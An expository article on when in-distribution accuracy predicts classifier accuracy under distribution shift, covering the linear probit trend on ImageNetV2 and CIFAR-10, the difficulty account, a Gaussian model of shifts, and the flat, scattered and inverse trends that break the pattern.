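# When in-distribution accuracy stops predicting accuracy under distribution shift: the theoretical conditions

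## The linear trend and the ways it can fail

"Accuracy on the line" is a pattern seen among classifiers built for the same task: those with higher in-distribution accuracy tend to have higher accuracy under distribution shift, and they fall close to a straight line when the two accuracies are plotted on suitably transformed axes. Where the pattern holds, anyone who knows the line can estimate a model's accuracy on shifted data from its in-distribution accuracy, and the model with the highest in-distribution accuracy is also the one to deploy. On some datasets, however, the relationship is nonlinear or absent, and on others the models with higher in-distribution accuracy are less accurate under shift.

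### Distributions, features and shifts

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Engineers train it on labelled examples, which theorists treat as random draws from a training distribution. This distribution specifies how probable each pairing of an input x with a label y is. In-distribution accuracy is the share of fresh examples from the training distribution that the classifier labels correctly. Shifted accuracy, often called out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, is the same share for examples from a different distribution.

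*Accuracy on the Curve* (Liang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of telling cats from dogs when most cats in the training photographs are indoors and most dogs are outdoors. The shape of the muzzle is a core feature, because its relation to the label is the same before and after any shift of interest. The background is a spurious feature, because it predicts the label in the training distribution but that relation can change. Exposure is a nuisance feature if cats and dogs are overexposed equally often, since it then carries no information about the label, though a trained model may still give it some weight. A cat labeled "dog" is an example of label noise. Large models often interpolate, meaning that they fit their training data with zero error, wrong labels included. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) calls this "noisy interpolation" when the data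 contain such labels.

A hypothetical example shows why the distinction between core and spurious features matters. Suppose a collection has equally many images of cats and dogs, with 90% of the cats indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors. A rule that uses only the background is right 90% of the time. In a new collection where half of each species is indoors, the same rule is right 50% of the time. A rule that uses only muzzles and is right 85% of the time in both collections is therefore less accurate than the background rule in the first but more accurate in the second.

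The probability of an input x and its label y is p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), where p(x) is how common the input is and p(y | x) is how probable the label is given that input. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies distribution shifts by which of these factors changes.

- In covariate shift only p(x) changes. A new camera takes darker pictures, but a cat is still a cat.
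- In concept shift p(y | x) changes, so that the same input now calls for a different label, or for the same label with a different probability. Two loan applicants with identical entries in a table may repay at different rates in two regions, because the table omits something that matters. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes shifts of this kind as prevalent in tabular data, for just that reason, and shifts in the inputs as prevalent in computer vision, where human labels stay consistent from one image to the next.
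- In subpopulation shift the data are a blend of subgroups, and only the proportions change. Liang and colleagues typically trained on 90% majority and 10% minority examples and tested on equal shares. A model that is right on 95% of the majority and 60% of the minority then scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5% in distribution and 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 60 = 77.5% after the shift, although neither subgroup has changed at all.

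These categories overlap when one looks at single features. Moving the share of indoor cats from 90% to 50% changes both the mix of subgroups and the relation between background and label, but the correct label of any whole photograph stays the same. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats even a complete swap of backgrounds between two classes as covariate shift. A statement that "the relation between features and label has changed" is incomplete unless it specifies whether it concerns the whole input or one part of it.

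### Drawing the line: ImageNet and ImageNetV2

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that served for about a decade as the standard test of image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set, ImageNetV2. They took 10,000 new images from the same source, the photo site Flickr, and from a similar period, and had paid online workers check them under nearly the original instructions. They then ran 67 existing models on both sets and plotted each model as a point, with accuracy on the old test set on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the new one on the vertical axis.

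All models lost accuracy, most of them 11 to 14 percentage points. The order of the models hardly changed, however, and the points lay near a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 percentage points.

A straight line on plain axes cannot hold over the whole range, because accuracy stops at 0 and at 100%. This line predicts a negative accuracy for any model that scores below about 18% on the original set. The usual fix is the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy by Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The probit value of 78.3% is the point on the bell curve with 78.3% of the area to its left. Since Φ(0.78) = 0.7823 and Φ(0.79) = 0.7852, that value is about 0.78. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, and 84.1% becomes 1. Accuracies under 50% become negative. For example, 44% becomes −0.15, because Φ(0.15) = 0.56 and the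 bell curve is symmetric. Accuracies of 0 and 100% correspond to minus and plus infinity, so a straight line on this scale never predicts an accuracy outside that range.

Four of the models, with accuracies from Recht and colleagues, show what the conversion does:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Original, probit | New, probit | Drop, probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
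| Fisher vectors (older, not a neural network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | −0.38 | −0.70 | 0.32 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.16 | −0.15 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.36 |

The drop in accuracy grows and then shrinks in percentage points, but stays at roughly a third of a unit on the probit scale. Subtracting 0.34 from each original probit value and converting back gives 23.5, 43.0, 67.1 and 72.9%, each within about a point of the measured accuracy. A constant decrease on the probit scale lowers accuracy most near 50%, where the bell curve is highest, which is why the percentage-point drop rises and then falls.

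Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, compared linear fits on plain and probit axes for 66 of the models, leaving out one of three Fisher-vector models. They measured R², the share of the variation in new accuracy that the line accounts for, and the largest residual, the vertical distance from a model to the line. On plain axes, R² was 0.988 and the largest residual was 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points. On probit axes, R² was 0.998 and the largest residual was 0.01. However, two straight pieces on plain axes, joined near the sixth least accurate model, reached an R² of 0.997, so the close probit fit alone does not establish that the trend must be linear on that scale.

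An R² near 1 also doesn't guarantee that models with similar accuracy keep the same ranking. The 66 models range from 21% to 83% in original accuracy, and a line can fit very well over such a wide range even if close competitors swap ranks. PNASNet came first on the old test set and third on the new one, while NASNet rose from fourth, with 82.5%, to first. With 10,000 images, the sampling error is about one point either way, which is more than the difference between these two models.

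### How widely the line had turned up by 2021

Early linear trends came mostly from rebuilt test sets like this one. The broadest early survey was *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), with more than 3,000 trained models and over 100,000 test-set evaluations. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, the survey reported R² on the probit scale of 0.995 on one rebuilt test set and 0.997 on another, each with 1,060 models. On test sets from other sources, R² was 0.991 for CINIC-10 and 0.995 for STL-10, and on images with artificial fog it was 0.990. It was 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years, even when the score came from the worst-performing region of the world, and 0.975 for pose estimation on rendered objects, though with only 39 models. The fit was weaker for wildlife photographs from new camera locations, with an R² of 0.881 for models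 pretrained on ImageNet and 0.536 for models that were not.

The trend holds across many kinds of models as well as datasets. Nearest-neighbour methods, random forests and kernel machines, which all predate modern deep learning, lay on the same CIFAR-10 line as convolutional networks. Changing a model's size, regularisation or optimiser moved it along the line, as did stopping training early or training on random subsets of between 1% and 80% of the data.

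Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to the linear trend, including tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital and some kinds of image noise, and they gave a model with Gaussian data in which the trend can be proved. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned over 31,000 networks and tested them on 172 pairs of datasets. They found a clear linear trend on only some of the pairs.

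### Lower accuracy is not lost prediction

Under a shift, accuracy can fall, and, separately, in-distribution accuracy can stop predicting shifted accuracy. People often call both problems "poor generalisation" without distinguishing them. On ImageNetV2, accuracy fell a lot, but in-distribution accuracy still predicted it very well. Recht and colleagues also assembled a variant from the images that human checkers had selected most often. Models scored about 2 points *higher* on it than on the original test set, and their scores again lay along a line. Prediction can also fail when average accuracy barely changes. For example, three models with in-distribution accuracies of 80, 82 and 84% might score 81, 79 and 80% after a shift. Their average would fall by only two points, but in-distribution accuracy would no longer be a useful guide to how they rank after the shift.

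Classical theory mostly addressed how far accuracy falls under distribution shift. Its guarantees have the form |in-distribution accuracy − shifted accuracy| ≤ d, where d is a distance between the two distributions. With d = 0.2, a model with 80% in-distribution accuracy may have a shifted accuracy anywhere between 60% and 100%. Within the limits set by such a bound, shifted accuracy across models could increase linearly with in-distribution accuracy, be unrelated to it, or decrease as it increases.

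Miller and colleagues wrote down what prediction itself requires. A pair of distributions and a family of models have the correlation property with tolerance α if one function γ satisfies

|γ(in-distribution accuracy of f) − shifted accuracy of f| ≤ α for every model f in the family.

For the linear trend, γ(a) = Φ(slope × Φ⁻¹(a) + offset). One conjecture is that α = 1 percentage point suffices for shifts such as CIFAR-10 to its rebuilt version, provided the models learn by minimising average training error on the training distribution alone. The definition includes a family of models as well as two distributions, so the line depends on both the data and the model population, meaning the set of trained models in the plot and how they differ.

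### Six departures from the line

Three hypothetical models with accuracies of 70, 80 and 90% in distribution and 55, 67 and 81% under shift would lie on a line of slope 1 on the probit scale, about 0.4 below the diagonal.

The mildest departure is a single model off the line. A fourth model with 80% in distribution and 75% after the shift is 8 points better than the others lead one to expect. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, named this surplus effective robustness and defined it as

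ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(in-distribution accuracy of f),

where β is the baseline that the trend of ordinary models supplies. Their reason was that in-distribution accuracy acts as a confounder: a model may score higher after a shift only because it is more accurate on the standard test set too. A training method could raise ρ while making a model worse on both test sets, so they paired it with relative robustness, the plain change in shifted accuracy that the method brings about. On ImageNetV2 the surpluses were small: 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, and −0.23 for one trained on 300 million images. The best-known outlier is CLIP, a model that learned from captioned pictures. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) describes its effective robustness as a vertical lift above the baseline, and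 adds that changing only the size of a training set, with its distribution held constant, does not produce such a lift.

The trend can be curved, with shifted accuracy still a function of in-distribution accuracy but not a linear one on the probit scale. For example, models with in-distribution accuracies of 60, 70, 80 and 90% might score 3, 4, 30 and 65% under shift. Taori and colleagues saw a similar sharp bend on ImageNet-A, a set of images chosen because a particular ResNet-50 misclassified them. Models less accurate than that network stayed near chance, and more accurate ones improved steeply. Liang and colleagues trained 500 models per dataset and found a smoother bend, which they called a "moon shape", in the relationship between accuracy on the majority subgroup and accuracy on the minority subgroup. Prediction is still possible when the trend is curved, but extrapolating from a straight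 line fitted to one stretch of the curve is misleading. Part of the curve may also be flat or slope downward.

In a scatter pattern, accuracy under shift has no relationship to in-distribution accuracy. For example, five models with in-distribution accuracies of 70, 72, 80, 85 and 90% might score 62, 40, 51, 70 and 45% after the shift, a correlation of 0.05. If the models have nearly equal in-distribution accuracies, such as 95.0, 95.1 and 95.2%, but their shifted accuracies vary widely, such as 58, 90 and 74%, the points form a vertical line. Teney and colleagues attribute both patterns to underspecification, meaning that several features in the data give high in-distribution accuracy, the training objective does not determine which of them a model uses, and some are less reliable than others after the shift.

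In a flat trend, shifted accuracy stays the same while in-distribution accuracy rises. For example, models with 70, 80 and 90% accuracy in distribution might all have 12% after the shift. Wenzel and colleagues observed a horizontal line close to zero, where nothing the models had learned carried over, but a horizontal line at 60% would also count. Shifted accuracy is still perfectly predictable in the narrow sense that every model gets the same forecast, but improving in-distribution accuracy no longer raises it. A correlation coefficient cannot distinguish a flat trend from scatter, because it is near zero for scatter and undefined for an exactly level line.

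When the trend is inverse, accuracy under shift falls as in-distribution accuracy rises, so choosing the best model in distribution does harm. For example, models with 70, 80 and 90% accuracy in distribution score 66, 60 and 52% under shift. Teney and colleagues call the underlying condition misspecification because the training objective conflicts with the goal, and they illustrate it with two classes whose typical backgrounds are swapped under shift. Wenzel and colleagues saw no inverse trend in any of their 172 dataset pairs, but Teney and colleagues reported it on real datasets in the same year. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found it in large subsets of standard benchmark test sets that show a rising trend overall.

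Estimates of how common these patterns are differ partly because researchers define the patterns differently. Salaudeen and colleagues count a correlation above 0.3 as accuracy on the line, one below −0.3 as its inverse, and anything between as weak. A correlation of 0.3 corresponds to an R² of 0.09, a much looser standard than the 0.99 of the CIFAR-10 plots or a tolerance of one percentage point. A dataset can therefore have a positive trend by this definition even when the trend is too weak to make forecasts from.

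## The difficulty account and what it rules out

The simplest explanation of the linear trend is that some images are harder than others, that all models agree on which, and that a shift changes only the mix of easy and hard images. ImageNetV2 gave some evidence for this. Accuracy fell on the main version, where on average 73% of the human checkers had selected each image. It fell by only 3.2 points on average on a version where that share was 85%, and rose slightly on the version made of the most often selected images, where it was 93%. Recht and colleagues, who built these versions, also proposed the account below, but as an illustration of how a line could arise, not as the true explanation.

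### From skill and difficulty to a line

Each classifier has a single skill value s, and each example has a single difficulty value τ. The classifier gets the example right with probability Φ(s − τ), which is 50% when skill equals difficulty, 84% when skill is one unit higher, and 16% when it is one unit lower. Within a test set, difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ².

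Accuracy is the average of Φ(s − τ) over the test set. Now Φ(s − τ) is the probability that a standard normal variable Z is at most s − τ, or equivalently that Z + τ is at most s. Since Z and τ are independent and normal, their sum is normal with mean μ and variance σ² + 1. Therefore

accuracy = P(Z + τ ≤ s) = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

On the probit scale this becomes a = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1), a linear function of skill. Let the original test set have mean μ₁ and variance σ₁², and the new one μ₂ and σ₂². Solving the original equation for skill gives s = μ₁ + a₁√(σ₁² + 1), and substituting that into the new one gives

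a₂ = u · a₁ + v, with u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1).

Skill no longer appears in the equation, so every classifier lies on the same line. The offset v is negative if the new examples are harder on average, and the slope u is below 1 if their difficulties are more spread out.

On the probit scale, AlexNet's accuracies on the original ImageNet test set and on ImageNetV2 are 0.164 and −0.151, and PNASNet's are 0.950 and 0.589. The line through these two points has slope 0.94 and offset −0.305. Accuracies alone do not determine μ₁ and σ₁, so we set them to 0 and 1. AlexNet's skill is then 0.23, PNASNet's is 1.34, and the new difficulties have mean 0.46 and standard deviation 1.12. ResNet-152, with 78.3% accuracy on the original set, has skill 1.11. Its predicted accuracy on the new set is Φ((1.11 − 0.46) / 1.50) = Φ(0.43), or 66.7%, and its measured accuracy is 67.0%.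 VGG-19's predicted accuracy is 62.0%, and its measured accuracy is 61.9%.

The difficulty account also explains why better models lose fewer percentage points of accuracy on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set. The best model in the published summary fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and the weakest fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The line through the raw accuracies has a slope of 1.69, but on the probit scale the slope between these two models is 1.00. Under the difficulty account, the new images are harder by the same amount for both models. The better model's drop is smaller only because the bell curve is lower near 100% accuracy, so the same increase in difficulty changes accuracy less.

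### What each premise contributes

The derivation rests on four assumptions, which fail in different ways: classifiers differ in a single skill, they all share the same order of difficulty, difficulty is normally distributed, and success on every example rises with skill.

The single-skill assumption means that one number determines a classifier's chance of being right on each example. Suppose instead that classifiers also differ in how sharply their success falls off as examples get harder. Let the original difficulties have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A gradual classifier, which follows the formula with skill 1, scores Φ(1/√2), or 76%. An all-or-nothing classifier that is right on every example with difficulty below 0.707 and wrong on every example above it also scores 76%. If the mean difficulty rises to 1, the gradual classifier scores 50% and the all-or-nothing one 38.5%. In a population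 that mixes both kinds, shifted accuracy will therefore scatter among models with the same original accuracy, even though the order of difficulty is the same for every model.

That agreement is a separate assumption. Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, call it universality of instance difficulty, meaning that if example A is harder than example B for one learning algorithm, it is harder for every algorithm. If groups of classifiers differ in which images are harder for them, a shift towards images that are hard for only one group lowers only that group's accuracy, and each group forms its own line. Kaplun and colleagues compared two architectures on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, each trained either from scratch or after pretraining on ImageNet. At equal overall accuracy, the two architectures trained from scratch behaved much alike on individual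 images, and both differed clearly from their pretrained versions. So the order of difficulty seems to depend less on the architecture than on the data the network was trained on before CIFAR-10.

Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, tried to measure difficulty without using labels. They averaged the class probabilities from an ensemble of ResNets, computed how evenly these were spread over the ten classes, and averaged the result over training. This "confusion score" had a mean of 0.357 on the CIFAR-10 test set, where accuracy was 83%. On three shifted sets, CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2 and CINIC-10, the means were 0.550, 0.538 and 0.640, and the accuracies 71%, 69% and 57%. Accuracy generally fell as the mean score rose, although CIFAR-10.2 had both a slightly lower score and a slightly lower accuracy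 than CIFAR-10.1. Most of the lost accuracy came from images with high scores. But because the score measures disagreement and not error, it counts as easy some images that the networks consistently misclassified, such as planes over the sea, a background that the networks had learned to associate with ships.

The normal distribution of difficulty makes the line straight on the probit scale, although Mania and Sra explain the close probit fit without assuming it. For any other distribution, accuracy on a test set is still the average of Φ(s − τ), and its rate of change with skill is the average of φ(s − τ), where φ is the standard normal density. The slope of shifted accuracy against in-distribution accuracy is this rate on the shifted test set divided by the corresponding rate on the in-distribution test set. Since φ is positive everywhere, the slope is positive. It stays positive on probit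 axes because the probit transform is increasing.

The trend can still bend a great deal. Let the original difficulties be standard normal, and let half of the new examples have difficulty −2 and the other half difficulty 3:

| Skill | In-distribution accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 24% | 42% |
| 0 | 50% | 49% |
| 1 | 76% | 51% |
| 2 | 92% | 58% |
| 3 | 98% | 75% |

As in-distribution accuracy rises from 50% to 76%, shifted accuracy rises by only about two points, because these classifiers already get nearly all of the easy half right and almost none of the rest. Someone who tested only models in that range would report a flat trend. A single scale of difficulty is also compatible with the sharp bend on ImageNet-A, whose images one particular ResNet-50 had misclassified, but it rules out an inverse trend for any distribution.

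The difficulty account rules out an inverse trend because it assumes that the chance of a right answer rises with skill on every example. Any average of those chances then rises too, so no choice of test set can reverse the trend. Conversely, if more skilled classifiers do worse on even one example, a test set made up of such examples will show an inverse trend. The assumption can therefore be checked one example at a time.

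### Examples on which better models do worse

Kaplun and colleagues checked this by plotting an accuracy profile for each image, which shows how the chance that a model classifies that image correctly varies with the model's accuracy on the whole test set. For CIFAR-10, they trained each architecture 50 times from scratch on random subsets of 10,000 images and evaluated it twice per pass through the data, so the more accurate models are mostly those trained for longer. They proved that under the account of Recht and colleagues, every profile must rise. A Bayesian learner with a correct prior has the same property, since its expected chance of guessing right on a given input cannot fall as it sees more data.

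Real profiles often fell over some range of accuracy. One ImageNet photograph shows corn cobs that look like honeycomb at low resolution. Weak networks classified them as honeycomb, and networks of intermediate accuracy seemed able to rule out honeycomb but not yet to identify corn with confidence. In another photograph, labelled "Dalmatian", only the stronger networks detected a soccer ball, which made them less likely to predict the label. Kaplun and colleagues calculated a non-monotonicity score by adding up all the declines along a profile. A profile that climbs from 20% to 70%, drops to 40% and then climbs to 90% scores 0.3. They counted an image as non-monotone if its score was above 0.1, and a significant fraction of the images in standard datasets met this criterion.

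Some of these images have wrong or ambiguous labels, and a decline on them is unsurprising because a better model should disagree with a wrong label more often. Kaplun and colleagues built CIFAR-10-NEG to try to exclude that explanation. They started from the test images of CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, and kept only those that a CLIP model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 classified correctly. They then trained several ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, scored every remaining image for non-monotonicity, and took the 100 highest-scoring images from each class. As the networks improved from 60% to 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, their accuracy on these 1,000 images fell by about 20 points.

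Choosing the most extreme images for one set of networks guarantees a decline for those networks. DenseNet-121 was the informative test because it played no part in the selection, and it showed the same decline. This refutes the premise as a general law for networks trained from scratch. It gives little evidence about how often a naturally collected test set would contain enough such images to reverse the trend, and a set that mixes them with ordinary images can still show a rising trend overall.

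Pretraining reversed the trend. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-NEG rose with accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 networks pretrained on ImageNet, and for CLIP models. CLIP had an advantage because its fine-tuned version scores 100% on the set by construction, but the other pretrained networks were not used to filter the images. Pretraining also removed almost all of the non-monotonicity on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set. Accuracy on the same labeled images thus follows an inverse trend in one model population and a rising trend in another, which is hard to reconcile with difficulty as a fixed property of an image.

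### Hard examples and shifted examples

If a shift only supplied harder examples, the models that do best on hard examples should also do best on shifted ones. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared nine vision-language models, which take images and text together, on both kinds of example, using yes-or-no questions about whether a photograph contains a given object. The shifted examples are objects that two scoring models, CLIP and BLIP-2, both match poorly to the photograph, typically because the object is marginal to the scene or has an unusual form. The hard examples are objects that an object detector, YOLOv8, identified with the lowest confidence in photographs from the same collection. Only 206 of the 5,079 shifted examples, about 4%, were also in the hard set.

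All nine models lost accuracy on both sets, but those that lost most on the hard examples tended to lose least on the shifted ones. The correlation between the two losses was −0.65. When Lin and colleagues redrew the hard examples 1,000 times, the losses on each new sample correlated above 0.9 with those on the original hard set, so the negative figure does not come from an unlucky choice of hard images. Four of the models illustrate the pattern:

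| Model | Ordinary examples | Hard examples | Shifted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 89.9% | 56.7% | 74.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 97.0% | 72.1% | 82.0% |
| InternVL2-8B | 92.8% | 85.1% | 65.2% |
| Gemini | 91.9% | 85.9% | 66.8% |

With nine models, a correlation of −0.65 just misses the usual 5% threshold for significance (p = 0.059). Single pairs of models are better evidence. If accuracy depended on a single skill, the model with more of it would have to score higher on both the hard examples and the shifted ones. But InternVL2 scores 13 points higher than Llama-3.2 on the hard examples and 17 points lower on the shifted ones, with more than 5,000 questions in each set.

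Despite this result, the account may still hold for a narrower population, such as networks trained on ImageNet alone. These nine models come from different developers and learned from different data, and "hard" here means hard for one detector. Yes-or-no accuracy also depends on how readily a model answers yes. LLaVA-NeXT answered yes to only 19% of the hard questions whose correct answer was yes. Across the nine models, accuracy on ordinary examples correlates positively with accuracy on shifted ones, at about 0.45, so Lin and colleagues did not find an inverse trend in the sense that matters for model selection.

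### Several skills instead of one

The obvious fix is to give each classifier more than one skill. Suppose it has two, one for shape and one for texture, and success on an example depends on a weighted sum of them minus the example's difficulty. If all examples in a test set have the same weights, the earlier derivation still holds with the weighted sum in place of s. Now suppose the original test set weights shape and texture equally, the shifted one (line drawings, for example) depends on shape alone, and difficulty has the same spread in both. Probit accuracy then rises with the sum of the shape and texture skills on the original set, but only with the shape skill on the shifted one.

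The trend now depends on how the classifiers differ. If both skills grow by equal amounts, the slope is 1/2. If only texture grows, the slope is 0. If classifiers gain two units of texture for every unit of shape they lose, the slope is −1. Each of these three populations falls exactly on a straight line on the same pair of test sets, while a population in which the two skills vary independently scatters. This could explain CIFAR-10-NEG if training from scratch trades one skill for another and pretraining raises both. But that only redescribes the result unless someone can identify the skills without using the shifted accuracies.

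With a single skill, two classifiers determine the line relating accuracy on two test sets, and every further classifier tests it. Classifiers must also rank the same on every test set, apart from sampling error. With two skills, neither prediction follows, and in-distribution accuracy alone no longer determines even the sign of the slope. Accuracies on two suitably different test sets would still determine both skills and so allow a forecast for a third set, once its weights on the two skills and its average difficulty had been estimated from a few classifiers. Each added skill requires another test set before any forecast is possible, and a theorist who may add a skill for every new test set can fit any pattern. Predicting a reversal in advance would require knowing which features the examples depend on and which of those features training strengthens.

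## The Gaussian account and the shifts that break it

The difficulty account assigns each classifier a skill but does not explain where it comes from. Miller and colleagues instead specified a distribution for the inputs of two classes and a rule for how it shifts, then calculated the accuracy of any linear classifier. Accuracy before and after the shift again falls on a straight line on the probit scale, but the line's slope depends on how the shift changes the features that separate the classes, and it need not be positive.

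### From two classes to a line

The two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, are equally common, and each input x is a list of d numbers. Inputs with label y follow a normal distribution centred at yμ, where μ is also a list of d numbers, with independent noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The classes therefore form two round clouds on opposite sides of the origin. A linear classifier has a list of weights θ, one for each coordinate. It computes a score θ·x, the weighted sum of the coordinates of x, and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative.

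The prediction is right when y(θ·x) is positive. This quantity is normal with mean θ·μ and standard deviation ‖θ‖σ, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ, so

in-distribution accuracy = Φ(a), with a = (θ·μ) / (‖θ‖σ).

The number a is the classifier's probit accuracy, and it measures how closely the weights line up with the direction that separates the classes. The shift then moves the class centres from ±μ to ±μ′ and rescales the noise from σ to σ′:

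μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ.

Here α is the share of the original separation that survives, Δ is a direction of length 1, β is the distance that the centres move along it, and γ is the factor by which the noise grows. Substituting μ′ and σ′ into the formula for a gives the shifted probit accuracy:

a′ = (α/γ) · a + (β/(γσ)) · (θ·Δ)/‖θ‖.

The first term multiplies every classifier's in-distribution value by the same number. Without the second term, all linear classifiers would lie on one line with slope α/γ through the point where both accuracies are 50%. The second term depends on how closely each classifier's weights align with Δ.

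Miller and colleagues drew Δ at random, independently of the classifiers, and in high dimension this makes the second term tiny. The squares of Δ's d coordinates sum to 1, so each is 1/d on average. The quantity (θ·Δ)/‖θ‖ is simply Δ's coordinate along the direction of θ, and its typical size is 1/√d. Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|a′ − (α/γ)a| ≤ (β/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d).

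The simulation used d = 100,000, σ = 0.032, α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = 1. At these values, the second term typically has a magnitude of 0.05 on the probit scale, or about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy for a classifier near 80%. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.14 for a single classifier and rises only to 0.23 if it has to hold for a thousand classifiers at once. In ten dimensions, the same shift would typically move a classifier by 5 probit units, enough to take its accuracy from 50% to nearly 0% or 100%.

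### Flat and inverse trends

Suppose that 80% of the separation survives and the noise grows by a fifth, so α = 0.8, γ = 1.2 and the slope is 0.67. A classifier with 90% in-distribution accuracy has a probit value of 1.28. After the shift this becomes 0.85, or 80%. The table leaves out the Δ term, keeps γ at 1.2 and changes only α:

| In-distribution accuracy | Shifted, α = 0.8 | Shifted, α = 0 | Shifted, α = −0.5 |
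|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 50% | 46% |
| 70% | 64% | 50% | 41% |
| 80% | 71% | 50% | 36% |
| 90% | 80% | 50% | 30% |

Miller and colleagues assumed that α is positive, but the algebra holds for any value. At α = 0, the difference the classifiers learned no longer exists, and the trend is flat. When α is negative, the difference reverses, so a classifier that relies on it more makes more mistakes. Noise alone can't reverse the trend, since a larger γ only brings the slope closer to zero.

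Without the Δ term, the formula allows a flat trend only at 50% accuracy under shift, and an inverse trend only if every classifier with better-than-chance in-distribution accuracy falls below 50% under shift. An inverse trend in which all models stay above chance also needs a positive constant on the probit scale. For example, models with 70, 80 and 90% in-distribution accuracy that score 66, 60 and 52% under shift fit a probit-scale line with a slope of −0.48 and an intercept of 0.66. The Δ term can supply this constant if all the models gain about equally from the movement along Δ.

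### Directions that the classifiers have learned

If classifiers differ in how strongly their weights θ align with Δ, and these differences are unrelated to in-distribution accuracy, then accuracy under the shift varies even among classifiers with the same in-distribution accuracy. The theorem rules this out by assuming that Δ is independent of θ. Even a small overlap between Δ and θ violates that assumption, and a shift can easily produce one.

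Miller and colleagues demonstrated this by picking one of their simulated linear classifiers and setting Δ to −0.03 times its direction. With their other settings unchanged, this lowers the classifier's shifted probit value by 0.47, more than nine times the typical effect of a full-length shift in a random direction. A classifier that would otherwise score 80% then scores about 64%. Other classifiers lose more accuracy the more their weights resemble those of the chosen one, so the classifiers no longer fall on a line.

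Adversarial examples, images that an attacker alters slightly to fool a classifier, are a real case of a shift that depends on the model. According to Miller and colleagues, ordinary CIFAR-10 networks correctly classified at most 10% of images altered by a standard attack. By 2021, networks trained to resist the attack correctly classified about 65% of altered images and 91% of unaltered ones. In-distribution accuracy therefore can't predict accuracy under this shift across a group that includes both kinds of network.

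Training data can also carry information about Δ. In another simulation, Miller and colleagues added 0, 50 or 100 training examples from a third distribution that resembled the shifted one. The extra examples raised shifted accuracy and lowered in-distribution accuracy, and the classifiers trained with each amount fell roughly on a separate line. In a similar but more complex way, pretraining on broader data can put a model above the trend of models trained only on the task.

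A shift can break the linear trend without an attacker or extra data if it weakens some of the features that separate the classes and spares others. For example, a background may lose its link to the label while a muzzle keeps it. The new centre μ′ is then not a multiple of μ, and Δ has to make up the remainder. Because this Δ lies among the features that the classifiers use, classifiers that weight those features differently will not fall on the same line.

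### A change in the shape of the noise

The line can also break while the class centres stay where they are. Let the noise have covariance Σ, a d-by-d table that records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The standard deviation of the score is then √(θᵀΣθ). If the shift changes Σ to Σ′,

a = (θ·μ) / √(θᵀΣθ), a′ = (θ·μ) / √(θᵀΣ′θ), and so a′/a = √(θᵀΣθ / θᵀΣ′θ).

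This ratio is the same for every classifier only if Σ′ is a multiple of Σ. If the noise grows more in some directions than in others, the ratio depends on which directions a classifier uses. Even adding an equal amount of independent noise to every coordinate changes the shape of Σ, unless the original noise was equal in all directions.

A simulation by Miller and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. Of its 500 coordinates, 490 had a noise variance of 0.5 and ten had a variance of only 0.005. The shift added 0.125 to every variance, which multiplied the noise standard deviation by 1.12 in the 490 coordinates and by 5.1 in the ten low-noise ones. A classifier with 90% in-distribution accuracy would score 87% after the shift if it used only the 490 coordinates, but 60% if it used only the low-noise ones.

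Training for in-distribution accuracy favours the quiet coordinates, which the added noise damages most. A ridge penalty, which is proportional to the sum of a model's squared weights, discourages the large weights that make use of these coordinates. In the simulation, the linear models that did well after the shift were those with strong ridge penalties. Models with an ℓ1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and so favours using few coordinates, did not do well.

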